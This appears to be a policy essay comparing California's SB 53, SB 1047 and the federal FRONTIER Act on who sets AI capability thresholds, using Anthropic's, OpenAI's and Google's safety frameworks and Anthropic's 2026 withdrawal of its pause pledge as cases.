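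Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had set off an early warning for a "critical capability level" in hacking. A model reaches that level if it can help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would put them above its "High" threshold.

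The committee argued that such thresholds show which risks a developer takes most seriously, and that outside experts can check the developer's claims by testing a model against the same thresholds. Wiener agreed to require developers to disclose their thresholds. So Google and OpenAI influenced the bill through documents they had published for other reasons.

The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's safety framework must address. One is the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law comes closest to mentioning safety levels when it adds that these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Because tiers are optional, a company can use a single threshold, and the law sets no maximum for it.

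Several of the other subjects follow from the thresholds. The framework must describe:

- what safeguards the developer applies in response to its test results;
- how it reviews those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- when it revisits the framework, and what prompts it to make changes.

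California adopted the structure of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies but not their safety levels. Under that structure, the company tests the model, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards if necessary and then decides whether to release it.

As one of his July concessions, Wiener agreed that a developer should tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed some of the developer's own capability thresholds, but the enacted law doesn't require this. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, so a reader can often work out that the model has crossed a threshold. If the company uses the model only internally, the state receives a confidential summary and the public may learn nothing.

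### What California can punish

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or submit a document that meets the law's requirements;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

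The last item gives legal force to a company's safety policy. Anthropic had suggested almost the same rule in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. Under that proposal, the state could act if a developer failed to "implement" a framework whose content was up to the company. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic praised the bill for making companies answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks or pay a penalty.

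The state can't punish a company for setting its thresholds too high. Suppose two laboratories train equally capable models, either of which could help a biology undergraduate produce a dangerous pathogen. In its framework, the first laboratory promises strong safeguards for any model with that ability, while the second promises them only for a model that could produce the pathogen without human help. If both release their models with weak safeguards, the state can fine only the first, because the second has followed its framework.

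This rule penalises the company that made the more careful promise. A lawyer at the first laboratory might well recommend raising the threshold, or replacing "we will" with "we aim to". Competition over reputation discourages such changes, since journalists and rivals can read both frameworks. It only does so if the frameworks are specific enough to compare.

The ban on misleading statements helps a little. If the second laboratory told the public that its model posed almost no biological risk when its own tests had shown otherwise, the Attorney General could sue even though the company had followed its framework. But the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can also redact parts of its framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and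 keep the unredacted text for five years.

A $1 million fine is also small for large frontier developers. Each has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of that. The statute doesn't specify whether each day that a company ignores its framework counts as a separate violation, which could matter much more than the cap.

### How the FRONTIER Act differs

The FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026, would also make large developers publish safety frameworks. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, reports that the bill adds one public standard, which is that companies adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether a company met it. These organisations could improve their methods over time, and the government could revoke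 the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

None of the published summaries of the FRONTIER Act describes a scale of safety levels. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates". Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that trying to write perfect rules and then freeze them wouldn't work, because the technology moves faster than any law.

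| Text | Who chooses the capability thresholds | Safety standard set by government | If a developer's thresholds are too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | The developer | Reasonable care, and no release that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the release |
| SB 53 | The developer, which must publish its approach | None | No penalty, unless the developer also misleads the public |
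| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No levels in the published summaries | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | A licensed outsider can find the safeguards inadequate |

On this point FRONTIER is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The second laboratory in the example above would comply with California's law but might fail a federal assessment, because the assessor would look at the pathogen risk as well as the company's promise. The enforcement powers are less satisfactory, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom itself wanted the government to have more ways to make a company fix a known gap before the risk became imminent. Changes that Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November 2026 would let officials order such corrections.

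### What Anthropic asked for, and how it changed

Anthropic never asked a legislature to copy its safety levels, although it published the first policy with such levels and so had the most to gain if one did.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic's main argument was that it lacked experience, because its own policy was new and had proved ambiguous in use. It also said that training a frontier model could take months, so a developer couldn't describe every later test in full, reproducible detail before training started. It wanted companies to experiment and expected good practice to emerge. In the same letter, Anthropic said that after two launches it considered the policy effective and the burden reasonable. These claims are compatible, because a policy can be useful to the company that wrote it and still be too vague for a court to enforce.

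Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published three months later, was noticeably warmer towards state standards. It called policies like its own a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute, and urged governments to act within eighteen months. It wanted three things from a law:

- Companies should publish their capability thresholds, the safeguards that each one triggers and their test results, and someone should be able to verify these statements.
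- Companies should have a reason to adopt good policies, because a company could otherwise "simply declare very weak safety and security practices".
- The rules should be simple and narrowly focused.

Anthropic offered several options for the second of these. Regulators could name the dangers that a policy must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to companies. They could compare policies and hold a company to account if its own fell obviously below the best practice of others. Or they could specify the standards that a policy must meet, which is very close to what Anthropic had told California in July not to do. The company wasn't sure which mechanism was best but said it should be flexible.

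Anthropic's sense of urgency may explain the shift. It reported in the essay that the best score on a set of real-world programming problems had risen from under 2 percent to 49 percent in a year, and that its own testers found its models increasingly useful for hacking. If danger was that close, waiting for good practice to emerge was riskier than it had seemed. But the essay was a general statement of principles, and Anthropic risked less by listing an option there than in a letter about a bill that might soon become law.

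SB 53 includes most of the first item on this list and little of the second. It names the dangers a framework must address, as Anthropic had suggested, but has no reasonableness standard for judging the company's response.

By June 2026, Anthropic's requests no longer included safety levels. Its framework for Congress names four risks and would give every covered developer the same duties. A company's published safety framework would have to explain how it evaluates each risk, which standards it relies on and what safeguards it applies, and name the executive responsible. The list of required contents doesn't mention capability thresholds, so on this point Anthropic asked Congress for less than California already required.

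The June proposal would require more in other ways. A developer would certify each year that it had followed its framework, and an outside evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the developer's overall assessment of each risk was right. Under one of the options, an agency could also act against a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. That power would partly serve the purpose of a fixed safety level, because the developer's own thresholds would no longer be decisive in judging whether a model was safe enough.

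In one place, Anthropic also replaced fixed levels with comparisons between models. A developer would have to publish a new report when it released a model that was materially more capable, in any of the four areas, than any it had released before. It would also have to do so if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Applying this rule doesn't require agreement on what counts as "level three", although people could still disagree about what "materially" means.

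### Did OpenAI or Google ask for their levels to become law?

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have publicly asked lawmakers to adopt its safety levels. When Sam Altman proposed licences to the Senate in 2023, he wanted a government agency to choose the capability threshold. OpenAI published its blueprint for Congress in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. It could have proposed its "High" and "Critical" levels as legal categories, but it referred only to "specified capability thresholds" and left others to specify them. Google's 2025 comments to the White House dealt with state laws and with who should be responsible for what.

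A company has good reasons not to ask lawmakers to adopt its own safety levels. If a statute contained OpenAI's definition of "Critical", OpenAI would need lawmakers' permission to change it, and a court could overrule the company on whether a model had reached that level. Google would also object to working under a rival's definitions.

Developers define their capability thresholds differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies and finds capability thresholds to be a common element. But Google's hacking threshold depends on how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, while OpenAI's "Critical" threshold depends on whether a model can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step direction. A model that makes ordinary attacks ten times cheaper but can't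 break into a well-defended system would cross Google's threshold but not OpenAI's.

The EU's code of practice also leaves the choice of risk tiers to developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that have to satisfy both the code and SB 53, includes sample tiers with a warning that the code does not prescribe them.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

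In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The edition that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contained the promise to pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic also turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. These included a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in use, and it promised regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals.

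The company gave two main reasons. Its announcement, which MarketNews reposted, said that capability levels fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The second reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

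The rewrite came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", so the rewrite is a fair test of what the law does.

It probably did nothing, because Anthropic keeps two documents. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) notes that it was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets out a tiered system for evaluating models. This description doesn't mention a promise to pause. That promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which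 Anthropic says "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

A company can therefore make modest promises in its legal document and ambitious ones in its voluntary document, and be fined only for breaking the modest ones. California's Attorney General could argue that a company can't exempt a policy from the law by calling it voluntary. AGORA's text of the law defines a safety framework by its function, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description as well as the compliance framework does. Anthropic would answer that the law requires a developer to publish a framework, that it has done so, and that punishing companies for breaking additional promises would discourage them from promising more than the minimum. Anthropic's answer seems slightly stronger, but a court could accept either argument.

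If the promise to pause had instead been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have had to keep it for as long as it remained there. If the company had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the state could have sought a penalty, and a safety employee who reported the breach would have had legal protection from retaliation.

Anthropic could still have removed the promise. SB 53 lets a developer make a material change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change doesn't need state approval and can weaken the framework. The law also sets no test for the justification, so a developer could presumably just say that its competitors are moving faster.

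A company could also use the 30 days to act on a change before publishing it. Suppose it decides on 1 March to drop a promise, releases a model on 2 March that the promise would have held back, and publishes the change on 30 March. For four weeks, its published framework would contain a promise it had already given up. The law doesn't specify which version binds the company during those weeks. The Attorney General would have a good case for the published one, and any statement that the company was following its framework could be misleading. A cautious company would avoid the problem by publishing the change first and releasing the model the next day.

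The law therefore prevents a company from abandoning a promise quietly, as Anthropic said, but the company can still do so openly. Requiring publicity would have added little in February 2026, because Anthropic announced the rewrite itself and explained it at some length. The rule is more useful against a company that wants such a change to go unnoticed.

A legislature could make such changes harder without setting safety levels itself. It might require 90 days' notice before a weaker promise took effect, while letting companies strengthen their frameworks immediately. Regulators, customers and employees would have time to object before a company released a model under the weaker promise. Companies would probably argue over which changes counted as weaker, and a company that expected a rival to release a model within weeks would consider 90 days a long delay.

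### Should the state set the levels?

Anthropic's own policy history is good evidence for flexibility. The company lists five editions between September 2023 and February 2026. If California had copied the first edition's levels into SB 1047, developers would have been working to definitions that Anthropic had invented, revised and then largely given up. A legislature that meets for part of the year and needs the governor's signature can't keep up with revisions this frequent.

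This is a strong argument against putting levels in a statute, but a weaker one for leaving them to companies. An agency could set the levels and revise them every year, much as SB 1047 would have let one revise the compute threshold. Anthropic objected in 2024 that state agencies had never built a frontier model. That is true, but they could hire people who had. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, compared an early version of Anthropic's policy with government guidance and recommended that a public or industry body define standard risk thresholds. IAPS thought that Anthropic's thresholds probably exceeded the ranges in that guidance. If so, the company was accepting more risk on the public's behalf than governments usually do.

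Competition is the best reason for the state to set the safety levels. Anthropic cited it when it dropped its pledge, and according to GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If a law required every large developer to stop at the same threshold, Anthropic's objection to pausing would mostly disappear. The February rewrite is therefore better evidence for a common legal threshold than for letting each company decide.

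Anthropic could reply that an American law wouldn't stop a laboratory in China that sold nothing in the United States. It could add that its June proposal addresses the problem differently, by letting the government block any covered developer's dangerous model. Amodei, its chief executive, seems to accept that disclosure alone falls short, since he wrote in an essay on his website that measures such as transparency legislation "are not enough". But the bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would have let a court block a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, much later than the point at which Anthropic had promised to pause under its old policy.

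The harder objection to state levels concerns measurement. METR's template has an unusually precise hacking threshold, which a model reaches when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a law adopted this threshold and a company's model solved 18 of 40 such challenges, or 45 percent. With so few challenges, the 95 percent margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. The company would say it was below the threshold, and nobody could prove otherwise. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 challenges. Even then, the result would depend on which challenges the testers chose and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance.

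The law could treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the whole range fell below 50 percent. This company would then need either better evidence or better safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy worked in roughly this way. Such a rule would be stricter than necessary for some harmless models, and it would burden developers who couldn't afford more testing the most.

Leaving the levels to companies doesn't avoid the measurement problem either. To fine a developer for breaking its own framework, California would have to show that a model had crossed the developer's threshold and that the promised safeguards were missing. Anthropic wrote the AI R&D-4 threshold and ran the tests, but still found its February 2026 judgement on that threshold more subjective than it would have liked. The Attorney General would therefore have had great difficulty proving the judgement wrong.
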